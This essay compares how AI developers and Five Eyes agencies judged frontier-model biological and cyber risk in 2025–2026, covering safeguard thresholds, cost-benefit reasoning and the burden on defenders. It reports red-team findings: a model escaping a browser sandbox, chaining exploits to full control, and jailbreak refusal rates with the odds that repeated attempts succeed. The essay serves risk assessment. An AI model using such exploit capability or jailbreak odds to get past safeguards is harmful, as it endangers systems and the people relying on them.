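AI companies must decide whether to release a model before anyone can reliably estimate its risks, and governments must decide when to issue a warning. These decisions show how well-informed people weigh test results in the two domains. In biology, developers have mostly added safeguards because they could not show that a model was harmless. In cybersecurity, OpenAI made its most serious judgement after its model produced working attacks on well-protected software.

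### Treating doubt as danger in biology

Three leading developers tightened their biological safeguards in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the developers' reasons. Governments requested this review of the evidence, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Its tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached the company's threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would show it. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, as "High" for biology and chemistry. It called this a "precautionary approach" because it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced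 the associated risks. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning.

These models did well on written questions, but none of the companies had shown that a novice could use the answers to get results in a laboratory. The designations are good evidence that the developers had serious doubts, but much weaker evidence that the models were dangerous.

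As of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for models that can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic argues that developing these takes rare expertise and judgement, and reports that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks.

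In its June 2026 safety report, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. In 2025, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as if it had reached the lower threshold because it was unsure, but in 2026 it kept Mythos 5 below the higher one despite its doubts. It may have wanted better evidence before declaring the more serious threshold crossed.

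Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, although it placed both models between the same two thresholds, so the label is only part of the decision. The threshold definitions can also change. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in an online policy tracker, lists a "clarification" of CB-2 in version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy. Anyone comparing judgements on successive models has to check that the definition stayed the same.

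### From doubt to demonstration in cybersecurity

OpenAI's judgement on Astra began in the same way. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It based this on preliminary tests and expert assessments, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It compared the situation to June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

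A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI declared the threshold met. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the answers during training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary account to full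 control.

An exploit either works or fails, and the software's makers can examine the flaw, so a few weeks of testing were enough to demonstrate a capability that had been in doubt. In biology, Anthropic was still "treating" its models as over the lower threshold 16 months after Opus 4. A comparable demonstration would require novices to make a dangerous organism, which no responsible company would attempt.

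The Critical designation still involves judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples are a browser, an operating system and the browser component used in the benchmark. OpenAI's summary also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly weaker than "without human intervention". Outsiders cannot easily check how much the experts contributed.

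In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also cites a real incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, as one of two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. The other was the early results on Astra. No developer has had a comparable biological incident to respond to.

The demonstration showed what Astra can do, but OpenAI's decision to release it also depended on how well the safeguards work. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one in a series of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses automated filters and monitoring, so the actual figure could be far lower. The refusal rate alone is poor evidence of the remaining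 risk.

### The Five Eyes warning

The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning on 22 June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), they expected the most advanced AI models to pose a greater risk to cybersecurity than previously thought and warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". One concern was that hostile states could quickly catch up with American models.

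The agencies issued the warning after Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, but about three months before the marked rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC later reported. The rise only partly supports their forecast, because the NCSC attributed it to hacking frameworks, not to the most advanced models.

If the agencies are right, records of past attacks will also quickly become less useful for estimating cyber risk. By contrast, the head of MI5 was still describing AI's effect on biological weapons as unrealised in October.

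### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues compare AI cyber and biological risk most directly. They describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven, with robust data for some risks and mostly modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others.

| | Cyber attacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in tests | Strong at finding flaws and writing malicious code, unreliable in long attacks | At or above expert level on many knowledge tests |
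| Evidence from the real world | Strong evidence that criminals and states use AI | Much of the relevant data is classified |
| Main uncertainty | Whether AI has increased the scale and severity of attacks | How far practical barriers still stop people |
| Main gap in the evidence | Measuring ability reliably, and separating AI's effect from other causes | Turning demonstrated ability into a risk estimate |

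The table does not support a simple ranking. The strong cyber evidence concerns whether attackers use AI, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how much extra harm results. They think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing but was secondary to other causes in data theft and the development of attack tools. Hacking benchmarks are closer to data theft and tool development than to phishing, so they barely test the area where the link between AI and a real trend is clearest. The phishing judgement also seems to conflict with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding that better emails had little visible effect. This may be because their data end in 2024.

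Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests can be wrong in either direction. A cyber score is too high if the model trained on the answers, and too low if the model got stuck on something a human attacker could easily fix. Most biology tests cover one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, so it is unclear whether their results overstate or understate the danger.

The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is out of date. Its statement that AI systems could not reliably complete long attacks no longer holds on cyber ranges. Its most favourable evidence of biological uplift was a company trial on proxy tasks. The Massachusetts laboratory trial, which found no clear gain on its main measure, came too late to be included. A later review, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), reached a similar overall view in November. It concluded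 that the evidence for AI-related cyber attacks is strong, while the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and experts.

Some of the agreement between the *International AI Safety Report* and other work discussed here is not independent. Malcolm Murray led a chapter of the report, Anson Ho and Patricia Paskov were among its writers, and Luca Righetti was an informal reviewer.

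### Why severity can justify acting on weak evidence

A developer does not need a precise risk estimate to decide on safeguards. It needs to know whether the expected benefit exceeds the cost, which is the case when

q × f × L > C

Safeguards are worthwhile when q is above C/(f × L). Here q is the probability that the model gives attackers the feared help, L is the harm this help would add each year, f is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguards, including lost benefits.

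In Righetti's model, the added biological harm is about $100 billion a year. If, for illustration, safeguards cost $1 billion and prevented half of that harm, they would be worthwhile whenever q was above 2%. A test that left the developer unsure whether q was 5% or 60% would still make adding them the right decision, but the expected harm could be anywhere from $5 billion to $60 billion a year. A biological test can therefore weigh heavily in a decision even if it gives a very poor estimate of the risk. For the same reason, a company's decision to add safeguards does not mean it has found the risk to be high.

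The size of the expected harm does not distinguish the two domains, however. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime. A 10% rise would add $50 billion a year, and the same assumptions would justify cyber safeguards at a q of 4%.

The better argument for treating biology differently is that it offers less chance to learn from mistakes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older industries became safer by studying accidents, which doesn't help if the first accident is irreversible or global. If a developer releases a hacking model too freely, victims and investigators may notice within months, and the developer can restrict it. In biology, better field evidence would mostly have to come from an attack.

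### How far precaution should go

One objection is that this reasoning has no natural limit, because no test can prove that a model gives no help. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a laboratory task without AI, and a developer wants to show that its model raises that rate by no more than two percentage points. With a 5% error rate, and an 80% chance of showing this if the model adds nothing, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group, nearly 20 times as many as the Massachusetts trial had. Even then, the trial could not rule out a relative increase of up to 40%, from 5% to 7%.

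Precaution already extends to small models. Anthropic applies CB-1 safeguards to Claude Haiku 5.5, its fast, small model, after running only automated tests, not the tests with human experts and participants that it runs for leading models. That may be sensible, since filters for a known threat take little effort to reuse, but it shows how a decision made under uncertainty about one model can become the norm for the next.

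If companies published a figure for how much risk they would accept, outsiders could object to too much caution as well as too little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. When a company says it cannot "rule out" danger, it could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance.

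### The cost to defenders and scientists

Restrictions also affect people who would use the same abilities to reduce harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work more than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. The broader filters on Claude Opus 5.5 also limit useful biology research.

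In cybersecurity, this cost could reverse the decision. If restricting a hacking model meant that defenders failed to prevent $20 billion of attacks a year, C in the earlier example would rise from $1 billion to $21 billion, and q would have to exceed 84% instead of 4%. The $20 billion figure is invented, but the example shows why it can be reasonable to demand a demonstration before restricting a hacking tool. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can move to downloadable models outside any company's control, while defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

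Lost medical research could also raise C in biology, though its value is harder to estimate. Chatbot filters may also give incomplete protection, because they cover only some of the tools a skilled biologist could use. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Novices probably depend more on chatbots, so the filters are more likely to make a difference for them.

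Developers try to reduce the downside of restrictions by giving approved users more access. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the general version has extra safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic applies the cybersecurity safeguards even though it no longer has a formal cyber threshold.

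### Severe cyber harm

The severity argument also applies to the most extreme cyber attacks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that developers and government institutes now consider a major AI-enabled terrorist event credible, whether cyber, biological or chemical.

OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, so a cyber attack that met this threshold would be unprecedented. Learning from smaller incidents might not prevent such an attack if a single flaw in widely used software let an attacker reach thousands of organisations at once. OpenAI restricted Astra before any such attack had happened, and its reasoning resembled the reasoning about biology.

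Recovering from a cyberattack is sometimes easier than recovering from a biological attack. An organisation with intact backups can rebuild its network, and a software company can send the same repair to every customer, though people may die if hospitals or power supplies fail in the meantime. Nobody can recall a contagious virus once it has spread, and vaccines take months to make and distribute.
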